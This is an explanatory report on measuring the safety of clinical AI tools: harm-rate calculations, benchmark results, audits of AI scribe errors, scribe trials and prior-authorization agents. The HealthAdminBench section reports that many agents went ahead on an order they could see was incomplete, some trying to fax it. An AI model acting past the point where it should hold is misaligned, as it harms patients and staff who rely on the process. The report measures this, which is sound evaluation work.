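The size of the problem depends on how often people use each function. If wᵢ is the share of uses that belong to function i, and hᵢ is the share of those uses that harm someone, the tool's overall harm rate is

H = Σ wᵢhᵢ

Suppose, for illustration, that diagnosis makes up 10% of an assistant's use and has a harm rate of 1% in good tests. Diagnosis then contributes 0.10 × 1% = 0.1% to the overall harm rate. Nobody has tested the other 90% of use, so as far as the tests show, its harm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 90.1%.

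Common sense and experience with similar tools rule out the upper figure, since people would soon stop using an assistant that harmed someone nine times out of ten. The diagnosis test does not rule it out.

Now suppose the hospital wants to claim that at most 0.5% of all uses cause harm. If h is the harm rate of the untested functions, the claim requires

0.1% + 0.9h ≤ 0.5%, so h ≤ 0.44%

To meet the hospital's 0.5% limit on the overall harm rate, the other functions have to be less than half as harmful as diagnosis, which has a 1% harm rate. Showing that paperwork is no more dangerous than diagnosis isn't enough, because if every function had a 1% harm rate, the overall rate would be twice the limit. A diagnosis test gives no evidence that the other functions are safer than diagnosis, so it can't show that the tool meets the limit.

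Direct testing could provide the evidence. If the true harm rate is h, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − h)ⁿ. For h = 0.44%, this chance falls to 5% at about 675 trials, so 675 trials without harm would support the claim with 95% confidence. If one trial did cause harm, the hospital would need about 1,070 trials in total to support the same claim.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and randomly sampled from the assistant's real uses other than diagnosis. It also assumes that reviewers catch every harm, and that the 10% and the 1% are exactly right. Neither 675 notes from one enthusiastic doctor nor 675 invented cases would meet these conditions. Harms that appear months later are a particular problem because the trial will look harmless at review.

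Collecting the 675 conversations could take less than two weeks at a hospital like Saint-Luc, the Brussels hospital with an LLM assistant in its EHR, where staff started nearly 15,000 in about six months. It would take more effort to have clinicians check each conversation against the chart and find out what happened to the patient.

The average harm rate can also be acceptable when one function is dangerous. Suppose 2% of the assistant's use is advice about medicines, 10% of this advice causes harm, and the rest of the untested use is harmless. The advice adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate, bringing it to 0.3%, which is within the limit. The hospital's claim would be true, but one in ten people who asked about their medicines would be harmed. A random sample of 675 uses would include only about 15 of these questions, and there is roughly a one in five chance that none would show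 harm. A hospital that wants to protect these patients needs a separate claim for each function, with enough trials to support it.

### Whether general ability carries over

One could object to this example that the same LLM does every job, so if it is good at diagnosis, it should also be good at writing notes and choosing codes. Several benchmarks cover enough functions to test this.

In MedHELM, Bedi and colleagues scored nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on five categories of work, on a scale from 0 to 1:

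| Category | Lowest to highest model score |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.61–0.76 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

The models ranked in roughly the same order across categories. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini led most categories and tied for first on notes. Exceptions included Llama 3.3, which almost matched GPT-4o on patient communication but had the lowest score on administration.

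The scores themselves didn't carry over between functions. The best model at administration scored 0.63, lower than the worst model at notes, which scored 0.74. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. A jury of LLMs rates free text such as notes, and a decent note with a few gaps can still earn a good rating, while a billing code is either right or wrong. Bedi and colleagues also suspect that models saw little administrative data in training. These explanations are hard to separate, particularly because 15 of the 22 subcategories contain only one benchmark.

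In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks that use text from real care, such as patients' records and online consultations, in nine languages. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on the medical exam and 44.2 on BRIDGE, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE. A BRIDGE score is an average of different measures, not the share of tasks a model passed. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) confused the two models when it reported that the best one scored 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on BRIDGE, and it wrongly concluded from the 44.8 that the model handled fewer than half of the tasks.

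The drop from 92 to 44.2 is still large, but the two scales differ too much to treat it as a 48-point loss of ability. Scores also depend on the prompt. When Wu and colleagues added five worked examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score of any model. Results varied widely by task, too. Without examples, the best score was 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another, 34.7 for summaries and 9.9 for matching text to standard medical codes. Six different models scored highest on at least one of the eight task types.

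Even so, BRIDGE provides some evidence for general ability. Larger models usually beat smaller ones, and most models with extra medical training did worse than general-purpose models. Darwin Research's *Study finds general-purpose LLMs perform better than specialized clinical AI tools* (2026) describes a similar result published in *Nature Medicine*. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all beat two specialized clinical tools on three benchmarks.

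### Two benchmarks for paperwork

The most current comparison comes from Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work. Its *MedScribe* (2026) tests how well a model writes a visit note from a doctor-patient conversation. Its *MedCode* (2026) tests how well a model assigns diagnosis codes to a hospital stay, using 2,755 real records that two professional coders had each coded.

Krishnan (2026), in *Measuring Healthcare AI Where It Actually Works*, reported a gap of 32 points between the two. He explains it by saying that writing a note is mostly summarizing, while coding depends on precise rules about which condition takes precedence. But the 32 points separate the best note writer at the time, GPT 5.1, from the best coder, Gemini 3 Flash. The gap within a single model can be much larger or smaller, as the leaderboards from October and November 2026 show:

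| Model | Notes (MedScribe) | Codes (MedCode) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.4% | 49.8% | 41.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.0% | 63.6% | 27.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.9% | 48.5% | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (thinking) | 85.2% | 32.7% | 52.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76.1% | 59.1% | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.9% | 55.9% | 14.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first at notes but 19th at codes, where it scores almost 14 points below Claude Opus 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks second at codes and 77th at notes. GPT-6 Astra is much newer than GPT 5.1 but scores slightly lower on both. A hospital that upgraded its assistant because the new model writes better notes could end up with worse coding.

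The two leaderboards agree more than the most striking cases suggest. They have 106 entries in common, counting some models twice because Vals AI ran them with and without extended reasoning. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.58, so a model that is good at notes will probably be better than average at codes, though there are many exceptions. The weakest models are mostly weak at both.

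The percentages are also a poor measure of how often a note contains an error. On MedScribe, another model checks each note against a list of requirements that medical scribes and a physician assistant wrote. In a small comparison with human graders, Vals AI used 180 checks for three samples, or 60 each. If that is typical, a note that scores 91% fails about five checks. Some of those failures could be trivial, such as a detail in the wrong section, and others could be serious, such as a missing prescription. The grading model agreed with the majority of human graders only 80.5% of the time, so differences of a point or two between the top models mean very little.

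### Rankings and error rates

Models that do better on one function tend to do better on others, which helps a hospital choose which models to try first. But a safety claim needs an error rate, and the same ranking is compatible with very different rates. Suppose one model makes errors in 2% of diagnoses and another in 4%. They might make errors in 0.2% and 0.4% of discharge summaries, or in 20% and 40%. The first model is better in both cases, but most hospitals would accept only the lower rates.

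Thirty of the entries that appear on both the notes and codes leaderboards from Vals AI score above 85% on notes, but their scores on codes range from 33% to 64%. A hospital that knows only that a model scores above 85% on notes can't tell whether it gets about a third of the codes right or nearly two-thirds.

A test on one function can support a claim about another when both depend on the same step and the test isolates it. An ambient scribe and a diagnostic assistant may both have to extract a patient's medicines from a conversation. If a hospital measures how often a model gets these medicines wrong in its own clinics, the result applies to both tools, provided they use that model and the same kind of recording. The result doesn't cover what happens after that step. The scribe may put the right medicine under the wrong heading, and the doctor may check a suggested diagnosis much more carefully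 than a routine note.

Poor results on one function predict performance on another more reliably than good results do. A model that confuses two similar drug names in a diagnosis test will probably confuse them in a patient leaflet too, so it shouldn't be used for either task until someone fixes the problem. Even a model that never confuses them can write a leaflet that patients misread. Before ruling a model out, testers should check that its poor result isn't due to the test's format, since adding five examples to the prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's BRIDGE score by more than a quarter.

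## Documentation: visit notes, summaries and drafted messages

Documentation is the most common use of AI that American hospitals report, and documentation tools, unlike many diagnostic tools, have been tested in randomized trials. But the trials mainly measured doctors' time and well-being. The evidence on errors comes mostly from other studies, which checked AI-written notes against recordings or transcripts, and the error rates they report depend heavily on how strictly they counted errors.

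### From the conversation to the signed note

An ambient scribe records a visit, transcribes it and uses an LLM to draft a note. The clinician edits and signs the draft, which other clinicians then treat as the record of what happened. *For the record*, a review covering dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that transcription only has to reproduce what people said, while drafting takes judgment about what is relevant and what to leave out.

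Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 test consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes against the transcripts. Most of the consultations came from two public collections, and the team wrote the other 40. These are some of the errors, each with a plausible consequence if the patient had been real:

| Where the error enters | What the scribe did | What could follow |
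|---|---|---|
| Recording | The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note listed an aspirin allergy | A doctor withholds aspirin during a suspected heart attack |
| Transcript or draft | Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine | The patient gets the wrong medicine |
| Draft, wrong dose | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets at a time became 500 mg | The patient gets half the intended dose |
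| Draft, omission | The note left out the diagnosis the doctor had told the patient | The next doctor can't see the reason for the plan |
| Draft, wrong person | A grandmother's cancer became the mother's | A doctor misjudges the patient's inherited risk |
| Draft, plan written as fact | The note recorded a heart tracing as done when nobody had booked it | Nobody books it |
| Draft, invention | The note of a telephone call described a physical examination | The next doctor relies on an examination that never happened |

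Errors can also enter before the scribe records anything. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits containing 20 interpreting errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. The first repeated eight of the ten errors made in interpreting the patient's words, and the second repeated all ten. They repeated only three and two of the ten errors made in interpreting the clinician's words, perhaps because the clinician's original words were also on the recording.

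Some information is never spoken, such as the label on a box of pills. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as audio, in simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, and only ten of those errors were omissions. The others included recording a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. Video seems to help with missing information but doesn't stop a scribe from recording false information.

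Errors like these also appear in real patients' records. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a woman who agreed to AI transcription and later found an invented claim of drug use in a medical letter. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found scribes making both kinds of error. These cases don't show how often such errors occur.

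### How many notes contain an error

Fox and colleagues tried to measure how often notes contain errors, using AI models as reviewers. One model searched every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to check. The researchers then had two models from different companies try to refute each of these, and a third settle any disagreements. This left 618 errors in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%).

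The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would often supply the patient's name, sex and visit date. Without the errors about identity and dates, the error rate falls to 24.8%. Errors appeared in 43.4% of the notes on recorded British consultations but only 18.3% of the notes on scenarios that the team had filled with traps, so those scenarios don't explain the high rate.

The rate depends much more on what the reviewer counts as an error. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict review found errors in 27.8%. The team then gave one of the same models the same evidence but told it to flag anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing, and it found errors in 96.5%. The right standard depends on what someone wants to know, so neither figure is the true rate. The strict count is more useful to a hospital worried about dangerous errors.

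Two clinicians checked samples of the surviving errors and agreed with 32 of 33. They also accepted all 13 of the rejected errors that the team had mixed in. Either the strict review rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error, and this test can't distinguish between the two. Of the 617 errors graded for severity, 476 (about three-quarters) could plausibly have changed a patient's care. Earlier filters had removed most of the trivial errors, so this proportion doesn't apply to scribe errors overall.

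Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite work by Asgari and colleagues, partly from a scribe vendor, in which doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If such errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 1 − 0.9853³⁰ = 36% chance of containing at least one, which is close to one note in three. A vendor's per-sentence error rate could therefore look much lower than an auditor's per-note rate even if the products were equally good.

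Studies also disagree about which errors are most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits but 23.1% in this one, whose reviewers counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. The results are closer when studies measure the share of notes with an omission. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 drafts of their own notes and found accidental omissions in 18%. Fox and colleagues found them in 15.4%. Both figures are probably too low, because busy physicians overlook omissions and Fox and colleagues' AI reviewers rejected most of the proposed omissions.

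### A public audit in Ontario

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) examined how the Canadian province chose AI scribes for its doctors. The purchasing agency sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Of the 20 vendors the agency approved, 12 had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine had invented information, such as "no masses found", and 17 had missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

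The agency approved them anyway because accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A vendor could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. The evaluators also didn't watch the vendors produce the notes. Vendors signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run the recording several times and submitted the best result.

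Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objects that the audit judged "2024-era scribes" and doesn't describe current use. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports a similar caution that the findings apply to tools available through summer 2025. Both points are fair, and two recordings are far too few to establish any vendor's error rate. But Fox and colleagues collected their notes between June and August 2026 and still found wrong drugs and invented examinations, so newer products haven't eliminated these errors.

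### Notes that doctors write themselves

Doctors forget things and make mistakes too, especially when they write up a morning's visits in the evening. An AI scribe with a high error rate could still be an improvement. Fox and colleagues didn't include any notes written by clinicians, so their study can't show whether it is.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared AI notes with physicians' notes on the same visits. Reviewers found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The study came from a scribe vendor, which would hardly want that result, though the reviewers also judged the AI notes more thorough and better organized. The 20% figure shows why an error rate for AI notes means little without one for human notes.

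Studies that use overall quality scores disagree on whether AI notes are better than human-written ones. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an Australian trial with 18 pairs of notes, the AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes scored higher on thoroughness and organization but slightly lower on accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 compared with 4.83. Fox and colleagues describe a larger study by Reddy and colleagues that compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. In that study, the AI notes scored lower on every part of a similar scale.

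Scores like these are weak evidence of safety. A well-organized note can get a high total score even if it contains one lethal dose. Raters may also disagree with each other. Fox and colleagues cite a test of the same scale on 220 emergency department notes, in which the correlation between two ratings of the same note was 0.07.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Falk adds that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review", so the safety of a scribe depends on how well clinicians review its drafts. If a quarter of drafts contained a significant error, close to the 24.8% above, and doctors fully corrected four out of five of those drafts, 5% of signed notes would still contain a significant error. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would then sign about one flawed note daily. The four-out-of-five rate is hypothetical, since Fox and colleagues didn't test what clinicians would catch.

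Automation bias could make the real figure worse. Fox and colleagues cite a workshop held by Britain's medicines regulator, where delegates worried that clinicians check a product's work less as it proves reliable. If so, a better scribe would make fewer errors in its drafts, but doctors would miss a larger share of them. Ontario issued guidelines telling doctors to review the notes but didn't require the software to make doctors confirm that they had.

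Discharge summaries tell patients and their next doctors what happened in hospital and what to do afterwards. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that human reviewers failed to catch some errors before the summaries reached patients. Assessing safety would also require knowing what share of errors doctors miss and how serious the missed errors are.

Reviewing a summary of a long chart is harder than reviewing a visit note, because a doctor may have asked for the summary to avoid reading the chart and is then unlikely to notice what it left out. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes Bodanki and colleagues' study of an AI tool built into an EHR. The tool invented details about 12% of the time and ignored most of the patient's records, yet doctors found it easy to use.

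Edit logs, which hospitals can collect automatically, are an incomplete measure of review because they don't show whether an unedited draft was perfect or unread. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how 1,295 clinicians edited their drafts. Its set of real notes is unusually large, although some of the researchers work for a scribe company.

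A second AI model could check the drafts, but it would have trouble detecting omissions. In a companion paper, Fox and colleagues measured how well LLMs tell flawed notes from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. The models scored 0.79 to 0.94 when something in the note had been added or altered and 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. When prompted to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, the model flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of clean notes.

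### Drafted replies to patients

A drafted reply can harm a patient sooner than a visit note can, because it goes straight from the doctor to the patient without a pharmacist or colleague seeing it first. Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee, and the AI tool drafts a reply saying it is, but the chart lists kidney disease. The reply reads well and would be right for most people, so a doctor who doesn't open the chart has little reason to question it.

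Researchers can measure automation bias here directly by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many doctors send the drafts without correcting them. The drafts need to be mostly correct, as they would be in a clinic, or the doctors will become suspicious. It also helps to have other doctors answer the same messages without drafts, because some of them would have overlooked the kidney disease anyway, and only the additional errors should be attributed to the tool.

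Researchers were slow to study messages and summaries. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 196 studies, published up to November 2024, that tested LLMs on real patient records. Of these, 122 were about decision support, 11 about summaries and 10 about communication with patients. Documentation received more attention than summaries or communication, with 28 studies in radiology alone, but drafting a report on a scan is quite different from writing up a conversation.

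### What the randomized trials measured

The journal *NEJM AI* published two randomized trials of scribes in late 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) came from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and the other trial came from the University of Wisconsin. The Wisconsin results here come from a summary by Consultant360, a medical news site.

| | UCLA | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
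| Design | 238 physicians in 14 specialties, randomly assigned to one of two scribes (DAX Copilot or Nabla) or to usual care for two months | Clinicians started using a scribe at different, randomly chosen times |
| Time on notes | Nabla 9.5% less than usual care; DAX no significant difference | 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less per day |
| Well-being | Signs of less burnout, workload and exhaustion with both scribes | Less exhaustion; no significant change in professional fulfillment |
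| Quality of notes | Physicians reported significant inaccuracies "occasionally" | Average scores from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5 |

In the UCLA study, Nabla saved an average of 23 seconds per note compared with usual care, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*. But physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, and the average covers all visits. If the whole saving came from the visits with Nabla, it would be about 78 seconds for each of them.

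Commercial influence is less of a concern with the Wisconsin result than with many others in this field. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) states that the university's hospital and a federal grant paid for the trial and that the software company contributed nothing. Consultant360 interprets the trial as suggesting that scribes reduce exhaustion without compromising accuracy, but the quality scores are weak evidence for the claim about accuracy.

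Outside the trials, clinicians' estimates of the time they save can differ from software logs. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours a week, but logs showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day, or 68 minutes over a five-day week. Burnout didn't change significantly. By contrast, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but the study had no comparison group, and enthusiasm for a new tool may fade.

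AI scribes have been tested less rigorously in hospital wards. *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) followed staff at several hospital sites before and after they got a scribe. It assessed documentation time, note quality and the experience of clinicians and patients, and concluded that the scribe reduced the burden of documentation. The study had no comparison group working without the scribe, so other causes, such as a quieter season, are hard to rule out.

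*AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study in which AI scribes modestly reduced writing time but made notes longer. A longer note contains more statements for the doctor to check before signing and may take the next doctor longer to read.

### Whether documentation is still neglected

There is a good case that researchers no longer neglect documentation. By early 2024, only four of the 519 studies in the *JAMA* review had tested note writing. Less than two years later, three commercial scribes had been tested in randomized trials in working clinics. The trials may also bear on safety. *Beyond Time Saved* points out that burned-out doctors report making more errors, so if scribes relieve burnout, they could prevent some mistakes that have nothing to do with notes.

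Critics say researchers and hospitals have mostly studied whether scribes help doctors. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review which found that health systems measure user satisfaction and ignore basic patient safety. A satisfaction survey wouldn't show whether a scribe had subtly changed what the record emphasizes and so affected later decisions, a possibility raised by researchers Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg (summarized in Developments Today).

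The UCLA trial reported one adverse event, a mild one. To see how reassuring this is, suppose that errors in the record harm one patient in 1,000 without a scribe and two in 1,000 with one. If p₀ and p₁ are the harm rates in the two groups, the number of visits each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

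If doctors in the scribe group used the scribe at every visit, the trial would need about 23,500 visits per group. It had about 24,000, which would have been just enough. But the doctors assigned to DAX used it in only 33.5% of visits, which would raise that group's harm rate to only 1.335 in 1,000. Detecting that difference would take about 163,000 visits per group. At its actual size, the trial could have reliably detected harm only if scribes made it about four times as common in the visits where doctors used them. Visits to the same doctor also tend to be alike, so the real requirements are higher.

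Even a much larger trial would miss harm that nobody looked for. UCLA surveyed physicians about safety and accuracy, but a physician who noticed a wrong dose would presumably have corrected it. The errors that matter most are the ones nobody noticed, such as an allergy recorded in error, which might do no damage until years later in another hospital.

Errors in notes are far more common than harm, so measuring them takes a much smaller study. Palm and colleagues found invented content in 31% of scribe notes and 20% of doctors' own notes. If a trial had the same rates, the same formula shows it would need about 243 notes per group to detect the difference. A future trial could record a few hundred visits in each group, including the group whose doctors write their own notes, and have reviewers compare the signed notes with the recordings. The reviewers would need to apply the same standard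 to both groups, without knowing who or what had written each note.

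## Administration: prior authorization, denied claims and billing codes

Hospitals also use signed notes to get paid. Billing staff take diagnosis codes from the notes, and insurers' reviewers read them to decide whether to cover a scan or an operation. Handler (2026), in *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can’t Yet Solve*, puts the cost of healthcare administration in the United States at more than $1 trillion a year, almost a quarter of all healthcare spending. Hospitals now use AI tools to ask for approval and payment, and insurers use them to decide how to respond.

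### One request, step by step

Suppose a doctor orders an MRI scan for a patient with back pain. The insurer will pay only after six weeks of physiotherapy, unless the patient has signs of nerve damage, such as trouble urinating. An agent handling the request would go through these steps:

| Step | Clinical judgment needed | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the chart | Choosing the diagnosis that justifies the scan | The insurer refuses because the stated reason doesn't fit |
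| Find the insurer's rule | Deciding whether the patient meets it or is an exception | An urgent scan waits six weeks |
| Fill in the form | Describing the symptoms and how urgent they are | The insurer puts an urgent case in the ordinary queue |
| Attach documents | Picking the notes that prove the case | The insurer refuses for lack of evidence |
| Submit | Recognizing when not to submit | The insurer refuses a request that was never complete |
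| Record the result | Almost none | Staff cancel the scan because they can't find the approval |

Finding the rule can require clinical judgment. An agent could count the weeks of physiotherapy correctly and still miss the one line in the chart about the patient's bladder.

Handler describes a test case in which an order for a feeding pump requires a recent face-to-face evaluation, but the one in the chart is more than six months old. The agent should put the order on hold without submitting anything and write down why. Many agents could read the date but carried on anyway, and some tried to fax the incomplete paperwork.

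### What HealthAdminBench found

That case comes from HealthAdminBench, the set of 135 tasks in four simulated systems that Bedi and colleagues released in April 2026. Hospital administrators helped design the tasks, which consist of 60 prior authorizations, 60 denied claims and 15 orders for medical equipment. Two billing experts reviewed 40 of the tasks, none of them equipment orders.

Software handles 1,177 of the 1,698 checks, such as whether a form contains the right code. GPT-5.4 grades the other 521, which involve free text such as the grounds for an appeal. It agreed with human reviewers 93.3% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. However, the reviewers looked only at answers from Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested. If it scores its own answers too generously, its results are slightly too high.

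The team tested five models in seven setups. All five ran in the team's standard software, and two also ran in their makers' own systems for operating a computer. In the main test, agents saw only screenshots and received general advice on using the websites. These are the shares of tasks they finished without failing a single check:

| Agent | All tasks | Prior authorization | Denied claims | Equipment orders |
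|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic's system) | 36.3% | 38.3% | 25.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI's system) | 26.7% | 26.7% | 18.3% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.6% | 18.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 5.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.9% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 13.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did far better in their makers' systems, so the software around a model can matter more than the choice of model. The results for equipment orders are the least certain because they cover only 15 tasks, and the 73.3% score means 11 of them.

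Agents did much better on single checks than on whole tasks. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's system passed 82.8% of the checks, the most of any agent. It passed 96.1% of the checks on finding information but 77.0% of those on clinical reasoning, such as noticing that a diagnosis doesn't match the procedure. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's system passed 61.3% of the clinical reasoning checks. These checks appear in 80 of the 135 tasks, though some concern operational decisions.

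Bedi and colleagues read Claude Opus 4.6's attempts and found three common problems. It rarely went back to the chart when an insurer's form required something it hadn't collected. It avoided downloading and uploading files. It also lost track of earlier details, despite having a scratchpad for them. The problem with files seems to depend on the setup, because both agents that ran in their makers' own systems passed more than 92% of the checks on handling documents. These two agents did worst on clinical reasoning and final actions, such as submitting a form or choosing what to do about a denied claim.

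The team trained Qwen 3.5, an open model, on worked examples from 100 tasks and tested it on the other 35. It finished 14 of them, up from six before training, while the best untrained model finished nine. But both sets of tasks used the same simulated websites, so some of the improvement may have come from learning those particular sites. The experiment doesn't show how well the model would work on an unfamiliar insurer's website or a redesigned form.

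### How errors on single steps add up

HealthAdminBench has about 12.6 checks per task (1,698 ÷ 135). If an agent passes each check with probability p, and the checks are independent, its chance of finishing a task with n checks is

P = pⁿ

If errors were independent, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's system would have finished about 9% of the tasks (0.828^12.6 ≈ 0.09). It finished 26.7%, which suggests that its errors cluster, with several in some tasks and none in others. For example, an agent that misses one download can also fail the checks on the attachment and the submission.

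Some of the difference comes from averaging, because tasks vary in length and short ones are much easier to finish. If half the tasks had five checks and half had 20, independent errors would give a success rate of about 21%. The evidence that errors cluster is stronger for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's system. It passed 78.4% of checks, fewer than GPT-5.4, but finished more tasks. With the same mix of short and long tasks, independent errors would give it a success rate of about 15%, less than half the actual 36.3%.

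Clustering of errors can help a hospital if staff can predict which requests will go wrong and handle those themselves. It also means that a failed task usually needs more than one correction. On average, GPT-5.4 failed about three checks in each task it didn't finish, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed about four.

If errors were independent, an agent would need to pass about 99.2% of checks to finish 90% of tasks, since there are about 12.6 checks per task and 0.992 to the power of 12.6 is about 0.90. GPT-5.4 would have to cut its failure rate per check from 17.2% to 0.8%. If errors were clustered, an agent could fail somewhat more checks and still finish 90% of tasks. HealthAdminBench may also be unable to record scores that high. An AI model judges about four of the checks in each task, and if it wrongly failed 3% of good answers, even a perfect agent would be credited with finishing only about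 89% of tasks.

Some failures would do more harm than others, but an agent that forgets to write a note gets the same zero as one that sends the insurer the wrong diagnosis. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to give up on difficult tasks, which lowered its score but might be the safest thing to do in a hospital, as long as someone notices. Bedi and colleagues also don't report how often trained staff would pass every check, so readers can't tell from the scores whether agents are worse than the people they might replace.

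### Newer scores and products on sale

The April scores are now out of date. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, lists Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 51.9%, based on a run by Anthropic. Anthropic used its own version of the benchmark, gave the agents instructions for each website and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the free text, including its own. Anthropic warns that these scores aren't directly comparable with the published ones.

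It is unclear how much of the rise from 36.3% is due to better models, because the older Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 51.9% in April in the team's standard software when it received a structured list of the buttons and fields on each page instead of a screenshot. Steel.dev adds that agents finish more than 90% of the tasks when given step-by-step instructions for each one. So the models can carry out nearly all the individual steps, and much of the difficulty is working out which steps a case needs.

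Anthropic's later reports don't show how much newer models have improved at administrative tasks. The healthcare sections of its reports on Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) list only HealthBench results. HealthBench scores replies in conversations about health, so it gives little idea of how well a model handles an insurer's form.

Companies were selling AI for this work before HealthAdminBench existed. In January 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare, a set of tools for care providers, insurers and consumers. *Anthropic Launches HIPAA-Ready Claude Agents and Tools for Healthcare and Life Sciences* describes support for prior authorization, appeals and diagnosis coding, and reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.3% on MedAgentBench. But MedAgentBench tests clinical tasks and involves no websites. Three months later, a newer Claude model finished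 at most 38.3% of the prior authorizations in HealthAdminBench's main test. The comparison is a little unfair because the product connects directly to some data sources, which avoids some of the clicking.

Direct connections to insurers would remove more of it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has given insurers until January 1, 2027 to open such connections for prior authorization. *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (Heath, 2026) reports that most insurers are still struggling to link their computer systems.

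Even with a perfect connection, an AI agent still has to handle the insurer's reply, which the simulated websites in HealthAdminBench barely imitate. CHI-Bench, a test from the company actAVA.ai, covers longer exchanges. According to the company's press release, *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows* (2026), the best of 30 agents failed about seven in ten cases. The blog Live in the Future (2026) reports that the best setup for prior authorization succeeded 30.4% of the time when it only had to prepare and submit the request, but that no requests succeeded when a second AI agent played the insurer and could ask for more information. Either agent could have caused those failures, so the result doesn't show that the hospital's agent performed worse.

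### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the government insurance that mainly covers people over 65, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026, CMS introduced it for 13 services in six states under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The services include steroid injections into the spine and electrical nerve stimulators, which CMS considers prone to fraud or waste. Private companies review the requests and can use AI to do so. Doctors can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, according to a Senate record on congress.wiki (2026).

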